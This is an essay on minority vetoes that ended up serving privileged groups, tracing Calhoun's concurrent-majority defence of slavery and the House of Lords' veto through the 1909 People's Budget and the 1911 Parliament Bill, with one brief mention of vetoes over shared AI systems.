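# Minority vetoes that served privileged minorities, from the concurrent majority and the filibuster to AI

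## What a minority veto is and when it counts as captured

A minority veto is a rule or practice that lets a group smaller than a majority block a collective decision. National constitutions, parliaments, peace settlements, international organizations and company boards all contain examples. Slaveholders in the American South, hereditary peers in Britain, segregationist senators and the great powers at the United Nations have all held or claimed one, although people who defend such vetoes usually describe them as protection for groups too small to defend themselves by voting. The question of whom a veto protects now also arises for AI systems that many people share, since a group could hold a veto over what the system says, does or refuses.

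### Blocking without enacting

A veto is only a power to block. The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a "veto player" as a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. The status quo is whatever remains in place when a proposal fails. It need not be old or popular, and it may be the absence of any law.

Minority vetoes often come from supermajority rules, which require more than a bare majority to pass a proposal. In a body of 100 members where a proposal needs 60 votes, any 41 members form a blocking minority, a group large enough to stop a decision. (With n members and a threshold of q votes, the smallest blocking minority has n − q + 1 members.) The same 41 members are 19 votes short of passing a proposal of their own, so they can only keep existing policy in place.

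The side that a supermajority threshold helps can change when the law does, though. Suppose a 100-member chamber needs 60 votes to pass or repeal a tax. If 60 members pass a new tax and the next election cuts its supporters to 41, the 59 members who want to repeal it can't. The threshold that used to help the tax's opponents now helps its supporters.

*Counting the Many*, by the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg, opens with three cases in which the outcome depended on the voting threshold. In 1982 the Equal Rights Amendment to the US Constitution failed three states short of the 38 it needed, and seven votes in three state senates would have made up the difference. In British Columbia in 2005, 57.7 percent of voters backed a new electoral system, and it carried 77 of the 79 districts, but it failed because the government required 60 percent province-wide. In California, the state supreme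 court recognized a right to same-sex marriage in May 2008, and voters eliminated it that November with 52.3 percent of the vote. A 60 percent rule would have saved the right. But if legislators had tried before the ruling to repeal the state law restricting marriage to opposite-sex couples, a 60 percent rule would have let a minority stop them.

Who can block a law also depends on the details of the voting rules. According to the Council of the European Union's guide *Qualified majority*, most EU laws need votes in favor from the ministers of at least 15 of the 27 member states, and those states must together hold at least 65 percent of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four states, so three populous states cannot stop a law that the other 24 support, even if more than 35 percent of the EU's population lives in them. An abstention counts as a vote against, so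 a government can help block a law without voting against it.

### Two meanings of "minority"

Imagine an island of 1,000 people. Forty of them own all the farmland and the harbor. Another hundred speak their own language, rent their homes and hold no office. The remaining 860 belong to neither group. A tax on land would pass easily, and so would a proposal to close the only school that teaches in the minority language. Both groups are outnumbered, but the landowners can also raise rents, close the harbor or move their money off the island, while the language minority can only vote.

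The tenants are a vulnerable minority because they are outnumbered and have no other means of protecting themselves, such as wealth, office or force. The landowners are a privileged minority because they are outnumbered but have more wealth, status, office or force than the people their veto would affect. If the landowners seized the government and abolished elections, the 860 would become vulnerable too, even though they are not a minority.

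South Africa under apartheid was a real case of this last kind. The United Nations' *Minority Rights* (2010), a guide from its human rights office, gives Black South Africans as an example of a numerical majority in a "minority-like or non-dominant position". The guide also repeats the definition that Francesco Capotorti, a UN special rapporteur, proposed in 1977. Under that definition, a minority must be smaller than the rest of the population, be non-dominant, and have an ethnic, religious or linguistic character that its members wish to preserve.

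Later writers separated the two conditions. Asbjørn Eide (1993), in *Protection of Minorities*, a report for the same UN sub-commission, kept the numerical condition (less than half the national population) and dropped non-dominance. He pointed out that such a group may be "perfectly comfortable", in which case he thought it meaningless to speak of a "minority situation". Sociologists have tended to keep non-dominance and drop the numerical condition. OpenStax's *11.1 Racial, Ethnic, and Minority Groups*, a textbook chapter, uses "minority" for groups that are subordinate or lack power. The dictionary entry *minority group* notes that a "minority" in this sense may be most of the population, and suggests keeping numbers and marginality separate.

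International law has never settled on a definition of a minority, and Nagy and Vizi (2024) warn in *Conceptualisation and operationalisation of minorities in international law* that this may easily lead to the abuse of minority rights. Vetoes could be abused in this way. For example, the island's landowners can truthfully call themselves a minority, and listeners who associate the word with people like the tenants will hear a claim to protection.

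Whether a group is vulnerable also depends on who is on the other side. The tenants are weak against the rest of the island, but their elders, if they held a veto over schooling, could use it against young tenants who wanted a different school. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025), an article on ethnically divided societies, raises this difficulty for group protections in general, because some members have interests that conflict with the collective one.

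### The ordinary case for a minority veto

Majority rule is easiest to accept when majorities shift, because the losers of one vote can hope to win another. In many ethnically divided societies, voters mostly support their own community's parties, so the same people keep losing even when elections are fair. A community with 35 percent of the votes may win 35 of 100 seats and then lose 65 to 35 on schools, language and public jobs. The majority has no reason to offer the minority anything and can exploit it for as long as the numbers hold.

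The majority has to bargain if the threshold is raised to 66 votes, because it then needs at least one member from the other side. It also has to bargain if the community has a veto of its own, because it then needs the agreement of the community's representatives as a body. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* takes a further argument from the literature on power-sharing (government in which the parties of rival communities hold office together). A community that knows it can stop the worst outcomes has less to fear from sharing a government with its rivals, and so may compromise more readily on everything else.

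Belgium is the article's example of a veto that seems to work. The federal House of Representatives has a Dutch and a French language group and normally decides by majority. If one group thinks a bill will harm its vital interests, it can set off an "alarm bell", which suspends the bill for 30 days while the federal cabinet looks for a solution. The two language groups have equal numbers in the cabinet, which must decide unanimously, and if it finds no solution, the government will almost certainly have to resign. The alarm bell, which the groups have hardly ever used, delays a bill and forces a negotiation, whereas an absolute veto would kill the bill.

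Schwartzberg lists the usual defenses of supermajority rules: they keep institutions stable so that people can plan, push legislators to build consensus before large changes, and protect vulnerable minorities. She doubts the last claim, because a threshold is a "blunt instrument". In a body of 100 with a 60-vote rule, a rich faction with 41 seats can block a bill alone, while a vulnerable group with ten seats must find 31 allies. Schwartzberg concludes that the minority veto "increases the capacity of powerful actors to thwart efforts at redistribution", and that it may hamper an expansion of basic rights as readily as it prevents their loss. Her objection is weaker against a veto like Belgium's, which belongs to a particular community whatever its size. Theorists have argued since the 1950s over whom such rules protect.

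Another defense of vetoes does not depend on the minority being vulnerable. The political scientist Barry Weingast, as described in Levitsky and Ziblatt's *When Should the Majority Rule?* (2025), argues that a lasting democracy has to protect the interests of those with the power to destroy it. His example is Chile, where landowners who feared for their property under Salvador Allende's elected socialist government supported the 1973 coup. Levitsky and Ziblatt accept that concessions to powerful minorities can help a country through a transition to democracy, but they doubt that established democracies still need them. Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden are among the most majoritarian democracies in the world, and Freedom House, which rates political freedom, scored all five between 97 and 100 out of 100 in 2024.

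That comparison is good evidence that a democracy can do without minority vetoes on ordinary laws. All five countries still protect individual rights through their constitutions and courts, as Levitsky and Ziblatt think every democracy must. The comparison is weaker evidence about poor or very unequal countries, because Levitsky and Ziblatt say that low inequality and welfare states help make elites less afraid of losing elections. Whether or not he is right, Weingast says openly whom the veto is for.

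### Capture

A minority veto counts as captured when its supporters defend it as protection for minorities but in practice it protects a privileged minority or serves an unrelated end. Both halves matter. A king who blocks a law because he is king has a privilege, and a bad one perhaps, but nobody has misdescribed it. A veto can reach the captured state by at least four routes:

- Its designers build it for a dominant group and argue for it in general terms, as a safeguard for any minority.
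- The holders of an inherited privilege redescribe that privilege as protection for other people.
- A dominant group takes up a procedure that had no protective origin and defends it as a protection for minorities.
- Politicians turn a veto that was meant to protect a vulnerable group to other ends.

Vetoes are often designed to protect powerful minorities. Levitsky and Ziblatt write that the minorities protected by limits on majorities include militaries, monarchies and the elites of departing dictatorships. Such elites often write protections for themselves into the constitution they leave behind. In Chile, Augusto Pinochet's regime reserved nine of the 48 Senate seats for its own appointees. In the first election after the 1989 transition, the center-left won 55 percent of the vote and 22 of the 39 elected seats, but the nine appointees gave Pinochet's conservative allies control of the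 chamber. The reserved seats were designed for a privileged minority, but whether they were also a captured veto depends on how their defenders argued for them.

Schwartzberg traces supermajority rules in general to bodies that had tried to decide unanimously, among them the medieval electors of the pope, who were supposed to reach one mind under divine guidance. When the electors kept disagreeing, a high threshold let them reach a decision while allowing for human error. Protecting minorities from majorities became the usual justification only in the past two centuries or so. A late justification can still be a good one, but people devised the rule to get past holdouts, so it was not designed to identify the vulnerable.

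*Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* distinguishes overuse of protective vetoes from misuse. Parties overuse a veto when they label more and more issues as vital to their community so that they can block them. They misuse it when they use it to pursue party advantage or a broader ideology rather than to protect their community, and this comes closer to capture. In Lebanon, for example, parties have used vetoes to stop electoral reforms aimed at corruption and clientelism (the trading of favors for political support).

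It is not always clear whether a veto is captured, and the same veto may be captured in some uses but not in others. Between 1998 and 2017, members of the Northern Ireland Assembly submitted 159 petitions of concern, which can subject a measure to a cross-community vote. According to the article, many of these reflected a genuine concern for communal interests and many others did not. For a veto like that, it makes more sense to call particular uses captured than to condemn the whole rule. Someone then has to decide which uses are captured, and the community that holds the veto is hardly a neutral judge of its own vital interests. The article therefore proposes that parties justify each veto in terms that others could accept.

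### What the choice of cases rules out

The cases that follow, from John C. Calhoun's defense of slavery to the present, were chosen because critics have accused each veto of serving the powerful or straying from its purpose, so they cannot show how often vetoes go wrong. Someone could find ten captured vetoes this way whether nearly every veto ever created was captured or only one in a thousand. Tsebelis raises the general problem, citing a 1990 article by Barbara Geddes on the bias from choosing cases by their outcome. He adds that a larger sample does not remove the bias if the cases that exist differ from those that could have existed.

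The missing cases are especially hard to find with vetoes. An effective veto may leave almost no trace, because a majority that expects to be blocked may never introduce the bill. Belgium's alarm bell has very little history to study, which may be the best evidence in its favor.

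## Calhoun's concurrent majority and the defense of slavery, 1828 to 1861

John C. Calhoun of South Carolina wrote the most elaborate American defense of minority vetoes, and the minority he had in mind was the slaveholding South. He was vice president from 1825 to 1832 and then a senator for most of the time until his death in 1850. Under his doctrine of the concurrent majority, the government can act only with the consent of a majority within each major interest in society, so any one interest can block it. Calhoun's *Union and Liberty* (1992), a collection edited by Ross Lence, traces the idea from an 1828 protest against a tariff to two treatises he finished shortly before he died.

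### The Exposition and nullification

As a young congressman, Calhoun was a nationalist who supported the tariff of 1816. He changed his mind as southern planters came to see tariffs as a subsidy for northern manufacturers. Congress passed an exceptionally high tariff in 1828, and that year Calhoun, then vice president, anonymously drafted the *South Carolina Exposition* for a committee of the state legislature.

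Planters sold cotton, rice and tobacco at world prices and bought manufactured goods that the tariff made more expensive. Calhoun put southern exports at $37 million a year and the cost of the duties to the South at $16.65 million, or 45 percent of that. He thought less than $2 million came back in federal spending. The estimate favors his case because it assigns all the duties to the region that earned the foreign money and none to northerners who bought imported goods. Still, a region that depends on exports does lose from a protective tariff. Calhoun complained that the South could not consume "the fruits of our labor", though enslaved people grew most of the cotton in his state.

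He also explained why the South kept losing tariff votes. The woolen manufacturers had been too weak to get higher duties alone, so they recruited the producers of more than a dozen other goods until they had a majority. The South then paid higher duties on all of these goods.

Calhoun based his remedy, nullification, on the theory that the states had made the Constitution as sovereign parties to a compact and had given the federal government only certain powers. He argued that if the federal government, including its Supreme Court, had the last word on the limits of those powers, the states would have no secure powers of their own, so each state could judge for itself. A convention called by the state could declare a federal law void there, and the declaration would bind the federal government too. The other states could overrule it only by amending the Constitution, which required the approval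 of three-fourths of the states, or 18 of the 24 then in the Union. One state could therefore suspend a law, and any seven could make the suspension permanent.

South Carolina tried to use a state veto in November 1832, when a state convention declared the tariffs of 1828 and 1832 void from the following February and threatened secession if the federal government used force. President Andrew Jackson replied that disunion by armed force was treason. No other state joined South Carolina. In March 1833 Congress passed a Force Bill, which let Jackson use the military to collect the duties, and a compromise tariff, which lowered them over nine years. The convention then withdrew its ordinance against the tariffs and nullified the Force Bill instead, which had no practical effect because the tariff dispute was already settled. South Carolina got lower duties, but through an ordinary act of Congress,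 and no branch of the federal government ever accepted that a state could veto a federal law.

### Madison's reply

Calhoun's best authority was James Madison, who was still alive and disagreed with him. In drafting Virginia's resolutions of 1798 against the Alien and Sedition Acts, Madison had written that the states could "interpose" against a dangerous abuse of federal power. In a report of 1800 he added that where no tribunal stands above the parties to a compact, they must judge for themselves whether it has been broken. Calhoun quoted the report at length in the *Exposition*.

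Madison answered in a letter to the congressman Edward Everett, which the *North American Review* published in October 1830. He agreed that the Constitution was a compact but argued that one party could not set it aside alone, because the others had an equal right to their own reading. He held that the Supreme Court should settle disputes about the limits of federal power, and that a state that lost there could turn to elections, impeachment or a constitutional amendment. If those failed, the state had only the right of revolution, which no constitution grants. He said that the resolutions of 1798 referred to the states acting together and gave no single state a veto.

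Madison also objected that nullification would let seven states dictate the meaning of the Constitution to the other 17. In a letter he drafted in 1833, he added that anyone who condemned majority government because majorities abuse power had to suppose that minorities in power would be less tempted to abuse it.

Madison's account of 1798 is a little self-serving, since the passages Calhoun quoted do mention a right to judge. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on what Madison meant. The three-fourths rule exists to make the Constitution hard to change, and Calhoun would have used it to make ordinary laws hard to enforce. Madison owned slaves all his life, and his disagreement with Calhoun here was not over slavery.

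### The argument of the *Disquisition*

In *A Disquisition on Government*, Calhoun set aside the tariff and tried to derive the veto from human nature. The book came out in 1851, after his death (Bill of Rights Institute, *Is the Concurrent Majority Theory Faithful to the Ideals of the Constitution?*), and so did its companion, *A Discourse on the Constitution and Government of the United States*.

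Calhoun begins by claiming that people are social but feel what happens to themselves more strongly than what happens to others. They come into conflict, so they need a government. But the people who run the government have the same nature and will use its powers for themselves unless something stops them. Putting a higher authority over the government won't help, because that authority would then be the government. Keeping the government weak won't help either, because it couldn't defend the country. Calhoun concludes that the protection has to come from the way the government is built.

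For Calhoun, voting is the first part of the answer. It makes officials responsible to the voters, and it would be enough if every law affected everyone alike. Since laws affect people differently, interests combine until they make up a majority, and officials who serve that majority faithfully will help it exploit everyone else. The chance that the losers may win the next election doesn't reassure Calhoun, because he thinks that uncertain tenure and the party warfare it brings make each side more oppressive while it is in power.

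Calhoun's main example is taxes. Suppose 100 people each pay $10 and the government spends the $1,000 on salaries and contracts, split equally among 60 of them. Everyone pays the same tax, but each of the 60 ends up about $6.67 ahead and each of the other 40 ends up $10 behind. Calhoun calls the winners "tax-consumers" and the losers "tax-payers". The winners gain from every increase in spending, and as a majority they can vote for more.

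Calhoun leaves out what the salaried work is worth to everybody else. He counts a salary as a bounty even when the recipient earns it, but the salaries pay for something, perhaps an army or a harbor, that is of some use to the 40. His point holds better for spending that mainly benefits the people or places that receive the money.

Calhoun argues that a written constitution protects a minority only as far as the minority has the power to enforce it. He expects the majority party to read its powers broadly and the minority to read them narrowly. Both can appeal to the text, but only the majority has the offices and the force to put its reading into effect. Interpretation and party custom will gradually weaken the limits on the majority, and if those are not enough, the majority will ignore the limits. Dividing the government into branches won't help if the same majority controls them all.

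So each interest that the government might injure needs its own "organ", an institution through which a majority of its members can speak. It must have a share in making the laws or a veto on carrying them out. Calhoun contrasts this concurrent majority with the numerical majority, which is a majority of the whole community. On the imaginary island where 40 of the 1,000 people own all the land, 501 votes are a numerical majority. If the landowners have an organ, 21 of them can stop a land tax that the other 979 people want.

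Calhoun admits that giving every interest its own political organ may be impossible. He thinks a government that consulted only "a few great and prominent interests" would still provide most of the benefits.

### Why he expected compromise

Calhoun takes seriously the objection that a government needing so many people's consent may be unable to act. When something must be done and nobody can do it alone, he says, people reach an agreement, because otherwise government stops and everyone suffers. His example is the jury, whose twelve members must agree unanimously, often on cases that divide experienced judges, and rarely fail to do so. He expects governments to do even better, because anarchy is worse than a hung jury and because people love their country. He also argues that vetoes would change who rises to power, since each interest would want representatives whom the others trusted.

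Rice (1991), in *John C. Calhoun*, points out how much Calhoun hoped vetoes would achieve. Calhoun predicted that they would spread "kind feelings" through the whole community, and that its parts would compete to promote one another's interests.

The jury is a poor comparison, because courts try to choose jurors who have no stake in the case. A jury of six plaintiffs and six defendants would hang nearly every time. The argument from necessity has a worse problem, because it only works if doing nothing hurts everyone. That may be true of an army in wartime, or of a budget without which nobody gets paid. But a slaveholder who blocks a restriction on slavery keeps the status quo, which is slavery, and loses nothing by waiting. Calhoun's phrase "when something must be done" does not cover that case.

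His other evidence is historical:

- In Poland any member of the Diet, the national legislature, could kill a bill and cancel everything else the session had passed. Calhoun says that this government lasted more than two centuries and twice defeated the Turks at Vienna. He concedes that it fell, and blames neighboring powers that manipulated the election of its kings.
- The Six Nations, or Iroquois Confederacy, had a council in which he says each of the 42 members held a veto, and they became the most powerful Indian nation in their region.
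- In Rome the plebeians, many of them ruined by debts to the patricians, refused to go on serving in the army until they won the right to elect tribunes. The tribunes eventually acquired a veto over laws and their execution.
- In Britain the king, the Lords and the Commons all had to agree to a law.

These cases show that governments with strong vetoes can last and win wars. They are weaker evidence that the vetoes caused this success, and the Polish case is weaker than Calhoun suggests. Historians usually date the first use of a single deputy's veto to 1652, and Polish reformers abolished it in 1791, after the country had lost territory to its neighbors.

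The four vetoes also protected different kinds of people. Rome's tribunes spoke for debtors against the class that could imprison them, which is close to a veto for a vulnerable group. Poland's veto belonged to nobles in a country where most peasants were serfs. In Britain, by Calhoun's account, the king represented the people who lived off the government, usually the strongest interest in any civilized country, and the Lords were the main recipients of the government's honors and rewards. Calhoun admired all four vetoes. He wanted each interest to be able to defend itself, whether or not it was weak.

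### Who counts as an interest

Calhoun says that the government should consult any portion of the community that its action may affect "unequally and injuriously". He doesn't say who decides which groups qualify, a question Lence raises in his foreword to the collection. Lence also asks what would protect a minority inside a state from that state's majority. Existing veto holders would be bad judges of new claims, since each new veto makes it harder for them to get anything passed.

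Calhoun modeled the concurrent majority on his own state, South Carolina. The coast, where the planters had settled first, had long quarreled with the more populous upcountry. A compromise of 1808 gave the coast control of the state senate, where each election district had one seat and Charleston had two. The upcountry controlled the lower house, which had 124 seats, 62 distributed by white population and 62 by taxes paid. Neither section could pass a law without the other. Calhoun called the result a government "of the whole people of South Carolina".

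The federal census of 1850 counted 668,507 people in South Carolina, of whom 384,984, or nearly 58 percent, were enslaved. They had no vote and no organ through which to veto laws. By Calhoun's test, nobody in the state had a better claim to one, since the law let other people take their labor and sell their children. Their numbers gave their owners more weight in Congress, because the Constitution counted three-fifths of them when it allotted seats in the House of Representatives. In *A Discourse on the Constitution and Government of the United States*, Calhoun describes this rule as leaving out two-fifths of them.

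The concurrent majority doesn't by itself imply that enslaved people should be left out. Calhoun added the premises for that in the *Disquisition*. He denied that all men are born free and equal, and that all people are equally entitled to liberty, which he called a reward for "the intelligent, the patriotic, the virtuous and deserving". A reader who rejects those premises can still accept his argument about majorities, but must also accept a veto for enslaved people. Slavery was already in force, so a veto over new laws would not have freed anyone, but Calhoun's theory also allows a veto over the execution of laws, which would have let enslaved people stop the enforcement of the slave codes.

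Another part of the problem comes from the theory itself. Calhoun assumes that everyone within an interest has the same stake in what the government does, so the majority of that interest can safely speak for all its members. He expects the wealthy to become the "leaders and protectors" of the poor in their own portion of the community. A planter could, on that assumption, speak for everyone on his land. If the government consults the country section by section, the conflict between owner and slave never comes up, because both live in the same section.

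Calhoun doesn't seem to have thought he was pleading for a special interest. According to Liberty Fund's *John C. Calhoun and the Merits of Minority Rights*, an essay in an online forum on his thought, he believed that free trade and slavery were good for the whole country, and his theory gave slaveholders "a good conscience". In 1837 he told the Senate that slavery was a positive good. William Cabell Rives, a Virginia slaveholder, answered that it was a misfortune and an evil, though sometimes the lesser one. Calhoun replied that a wise and virtuous man who believed slavery was evil was bound to try to end it. Lence says that Calhoun protested at once that the "positive good" remark was taken out of context, but his reply to Rives makes the remark hard to read as a slip.

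Nullification and the concurrent majority therefore fit the definition of a captured veto from the beginning. Calhoun defended them as protection for minorities in general, but the people they would have protected were slaveholders.

### The veto the slave states had in the Senate

While Calhoun argued for a formal veto, the slave states already had an informal one in the Senate, where every state has two seats whatever its population. From Missouri's admission in 1821 until 1850, Congress kept the number of free and slave states equal, apart from short periods when the slave states were ahead. Arkansas joined as a slave state in 1836 and Michigan as a free state in 1837. Florida and Texas joined as slave states in 1845, followed by the free states of Iowa in 1846 and Wisconsin in 1848, which brought the total to 15 of each. Bills need a majority to pass, so the 30 senators from slave states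 could defeat any bill if they voted together, unless the vice president broke a tie against them.

The North had more people and so controlled the House. In 1846 and again in 1847, the House passed the Wilmot Proviso, which would have banned slavery from any territory taken from Mexico, but the Senate never agreed to it. The balance between slave and free states in the Senate depended on admitting states in rough pairs, since the Constitution did not require it. The slave states therefore needed new territory to keep the balance for as long as the free states kept growing.

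Calhoun knew that the balance was failing when he wrote the *Discourse*. He blamed the federal government for closing territory to slavery, beginning with the Northwest Ordinance of 1787, and he thought that restoring strict limits on federal power would no longer save the South. He suggested amending the Constitution to create two presidents, one chosen by each section, who would both have to approve every act of Congress. His theory allowed any number of interests to hold a veto, but this plan gave one to only two, the North and the South, which were divided by slavery. Calhoun admitted that only the northern states had the votes to adopt the amendment, and he offered them little reason to do so beyond saving the Union.

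California entered as a free state in September 1850, just over five months after Calhoun's death, leaving the slave states outnumbered 16 to 15. From then on they needed northern votes to block a bill. For several years they got them, mostly from Democrats. In 1854 northern Democrats also helped pass the Kansas-Nebraska Act, which opened land to slavery that Congress had closed to it in 1820. The slave states now depended on the Democratic Party, which split in 1860 and lost the presidential election to Abraham Lincoln. He won without a single electoral vote from a slave state, and South Carolina seceded that December.

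The South still had ways to block measures against slavery. If its senators had stayed, Lincoln's Republicans would not have controlled the Senate in 1861. The fifteen slave states could also have blocked an amendment abolishing slavery until the Union had 60 states, when the 45 free states would have made up the three-fourths needed to ratify it. The slave states had lost the power to block on their own a ban on slavery in the territories, along with any assurance of winning the presidency. Those losses were serious to people who expected slavery to need room to grow, but they reduced the South's control over the country's future more than its ability to protect slavery at home.

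### What readers since have kept and rejected

The Liberty Fund essay, a response to the scholar Keith Whittington, agrees with him that Calhoun's analysis of majority rule has held up better than his remedy. It argues that Calhoun's account of how a majority consolidates its power can explain societies that never had slavery, where religion, language or ethnicity divides a permanent majority from a permanent minority. An essay in the literary quarterly VQR moves the doctrine from politics to economics, arguing that it applies to the present if "interest group" replaces Calhoun's "state".

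There is a good case for keeping this part of Calhoun's analysis. He saw that fair elections don't protect people who lose every time, and that the winners will interpret any written limits on their own power. The analysis fits a small language community, for example, better than it fits the South of his day. Southern slaveholders held the presidency for about two-thirds of the years between 1789 and 1861, so they were not permanent losers.

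Calhoun's remedy, the mutual veto, is harder to defend. Liberty Fund's essayist thinks that mutual vetoes lead to gridlock and disunion, and compares Calhoun to a patient who keeps demanding a treatment that makes the disease worse. In a polarized country, each side fears it will lose everything if it is defeated once, so it uses any veto it has to prevent that.

Calhoun's own premises also weaken the case for his remedy. If people put their own interests first, a group with a veto will demand concessions for its consent, and the group most comfortable with the status quo can demand the most. Calhoun could reply that self-interest makes people bargain when nobody can win alone. The record gives him some support, because Congress reached large compromises in 1833 and 1850, when each section could block the other. But the 1850 compromise came partly at the expense of people who had no veto,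 since it included a harsher law for returning escaped slaves to their owners.

South Carolina's own convention showed the problem with letting a majority represent a whole interest. A large minority of the state's white voters opposed nullification in 1832, and the convention's ordinance required state officials to swear to enforce it. Calhoun's theory gave these Unionists, a minority within a minority, no veto. Later defenders of vetoes adopted his argument for the outnumbered without solving that problem. They included southern senators who filibustered civil rights bills and South Africa's National Party, which proposed vetoes for groups.

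## The House of Lords veto, the People's Budget and the Parliament Act 1911

The House of Lords, whose veto Calhoun admired, kept that veto until 1911. Almost all of its roughly 600 members sat because they held hereditary titles, and most of the rest were bishops. They could block any bill the elected House of Commons sent them, and voters could not remove them.

### A veto that fell on one party

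By custom the Lords left money bills, which deal with tax and spending, to the Commons. The last serious quarrel had come in 1860, when the Commons voted to abolish the duty on paper and the Lords refused. The next year the Commons put the abolition into one bill with the rest of the year's taxes. The Lords could then keep the duty only by rejecting the whole bill, and they gave way. H. H. Asquith, the Liberal prime minister, recalled the episode in a December 1909 speech recorded in Hansard, Parliament's official record. He compared the Lords' right to reject a money bill with the monarch's right to refuse assent. Both still existed in law, he said, but the royal veto had lapsed in practice through long disuse.

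No such custom protected other bills, and the Lords' veto over them mostly hurt the Liberals. A large majority of the Lords were Unionists, meaning Conservatives and the former Liberals who had joined them to oppose Home Rule, a plan for a separate Irish parliament. In 1893 William Gladstone's Liberal government got a Home Rule bill through the Commons by a slim majority. The Lords rejected it by 419 votes to 41, according to the Journal of Liberal History's *Gladstone's second attempt to pass Irish Home Rule is crushed*. The Lords put up little opposition to the Unionist governments that followed from 1895 to 1905.

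After the Liberals won a landslide in 1906, the Lords began blocking their bills again. By the end of that year the Lords had wrecked a bill on church schools and rejected one to stop property owners from voting in more than one constituency. In 1907 they rejected a bill to value land in Scotland, and the government dropped a second version in 1908 after the Lords amended it. Later in 1908 they rejected a bill to reduce the number of pubs.

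The Lords did let some bills through, including the Trade Disputes Bill of 1906, which protected trade unions from lawsuits over strikes. Lord Lansdowne, the Unionist leader in the Lords, complained that it placed certain classes outside the law. But The Spectator of 8 December 1906 reported with astonishment that he would not vote against it, because he thought it a poor issue for the Lords to make a stand on.

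### The budget of 1909

David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, presented the People's Budget on 29 April 1909 to pay for old-age pensions and new battleships. He raised the top rate of income tax to 1s 8d in the pound, or about 8 percent, and put up the duties on inherited estates, spirits, tobacco and pub licenses. He also proposed new taxes on land. One took a fifth of any rise in a site's value that its owner had done nothing to create, and another charged a halfpenny in the pound each year (about 0.2 percent) on undeveloped land. To collect them, the state would have to value land across the country.

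The Commons passed the budget in early November by 379 votes to 149, The Spectator reported on 6 November 1909. On 30 November the Lords voted 350 to 75 for Lansdowne's motion to withhold consent until the country had judged the bill. The Spectator of 4 December 1909 reported these figures and a warning from Lord Crewe, the Liberal leader in the Lords, that his party would now seek guarantees by statute against such vetoes. Asquith called the vote a breach of the constitution and asked the king to dissolve Parliament.

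### The right to be consulted

Lansdowne had made the peers' case in a long speech, recorded in Hansard's *Finance Bill*. He first argued that the Lords had the legal right to reject a tax bill. Even the Commons had said, in a dispute of 1689, that the Lords must "pass all or reject all" of such a bill, and two Liberal leaders in the Lords had said the same in the 1890s.

He then argued that the Commons was abusing the custom on money bills. The Lords had dealt with land valuation and pub licensing as ordinary bills in 1907 and 1908, and nobody had denied their right to do so. Now the government had put both subjects into a finance bill and told the peers not to interfere. He asked what would stop a government from putting Home Rule into a budget if this succeeded.

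Lansdowne's main argument was that the voters should decide. Ministers themselves had said that this was no ordinary budget, and one had called it a "tremendous question never put to the country". Lansdowne said the peers wanted the government to hold an election first and would accept the result, and he denied that they wanted to kill the Budget. "Is your Budget so perishable that it will not keep for six weeks?" he asked. On this view, the peers were protecting the people's right to be consulted before a great change.

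This is a better defense than Calhoun's. It doesn't let the veto holder preserve anything permanently, and it appeals to majority rule. A government with a large majority can pass laws its voters never expected, and nothing in the British constitution required it to ask them.

Lansdowne also objected that the land taxes "single out for specially severe treatment a class that does not merit such treatment", and he described landowners as sufferers and victims. He said that more than half of the estates that paid death duties the year before were worth between £5,000 and £25,000, and that these were not the fortunes of very wealthy people. A farm laborer at the time typically earned less than £1 a week. Parliament repealed most of the land taxes in 1920 after they had raised very little. Some of Lansdowne's complaints about them were sound, but he was speaking for landowners in a House full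 of them.

### Testing the claim

No party won a majority in the election of January 1910. The Liberals won 274 seats and the Unionists 272, although the Unionists had the larger share of the vote, about 47 percent to 43.5. Asquith stayed in office with the support of 40 Labour members and 71 from the Irish Parliamentary Party, which wanted Home Rule and disliked the budget's tax on whiskey. The peers had promised to accept the result of an election, and in April they let the budget through without a vote, although they could have argued that the country had not approved it.

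Two earlier episodes also fit their claim. After the Lords defeated Home Rule in 1893, the Unionists won the next election easily, so the peers had probably judged the voters better than Gladstone had. The peers also hated the Trade Disputes Bill, but it had obvious popular support and they let it pass.

Lansdowne's argument fits the years of Unionist government badly. The Unionists won the election of 1900 on the war in South Africa, then used their majority to reorganize the schools in 1902 and to give pub owners compensation for lost licenses in 1904. Neither had been the issue at the election, yet the Lords passed both without asking for another election. They then blocked Liberal attempts to change those laws. Their veto of the schools bill of 1906 is especially hard to reconcile with Lansdowne's argument, since schools had been a prominent issue in the election that the Liberals had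 just won. The bill also threatened Catholic schools, many of which taught the children of poor Irish families, so that veto did protect some vulnerable people along with the Church of England. The Lords also saved the extra votes of property owners, which a House that cared mainly about the rights of voters had no good reason to do.

The peers' principle was respectable, but they applied it only to Liberal governments, which gave the Unionists a serious advantage. A Unionist opposition could use the Lords to force an election when a Liberal government was unpopular, while a Unionist government could finish its term without that threat. The peers never had to face the voters. Asquith said that if the precedent stood, no government would be safe.

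The peers fit the definition of a captured veto less neatly than Calhoun does, because they mostly claimed to protect the electorate, not a minority. On Ireland, though, they did claim to protect a minority, and the veto protected Protestants and landowners who feared a Catholic majority in Dublin. But Irish nationalists were a minority in the United Kingdom, and they had won most Irish seats at every election since 1885 without getting Home Rule. Each side could call itself outnumbered, depending on whether it counted Ireland alone or the whole United Kingdom, but the Lords gave a veto only to the side that owned most of the land.

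### The second election and the threat to create peers

The Liberals now set out to limit the veto. King Edward VII died in May 1910, and talks between the parties failed that autumn. In November Asquith obtained a secret promise from the new king, George V, to create enough new peers to outvote the Lords if the Liberals won another election and the Lords still refused to give way. The December election barely changed the number of seats each party held, and Asquith kept his majority with Irish and Labour support.

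In 1911 the Lords amended the Parliament Bill rather than reject it. Under an amendment by Lansdowne, certain bills would need a popular vote to become law over the Lords' objection. These were bills that affected the Crown or the Protestant succession, bills that set up a parliament in Ireland, Scotland, Wales or England, and any other bill that a joint committee thought raised "an issue of great gravity" on which the voters had not sufficiently spoken. The committee would have three members from each House, and the Speaker of the Commons would have the casting vote.

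This amendment was the peers' principle in its fairest form. In a referendum people vote on one law, whereas in an election they choose a government and settle every issue at once. Hansard for 10 August 1911 records that Lord Rosebery, a former Liberal prime minister who detested the bill, doubted that voters who had rejected the Lords' veto in the two elections of 1910 had also approved Home Rule. His doubt also weakens Lansdowne's position of 1909, since a general election could not show clearly what voters thought of the budget. The amendment would have applied to Unionist bills too. But it named Home Rule in advance as a subject that needed a popular vote, and the peers proposed it only when they were about to lose the power to block bills themselves. The Commons rejected it.

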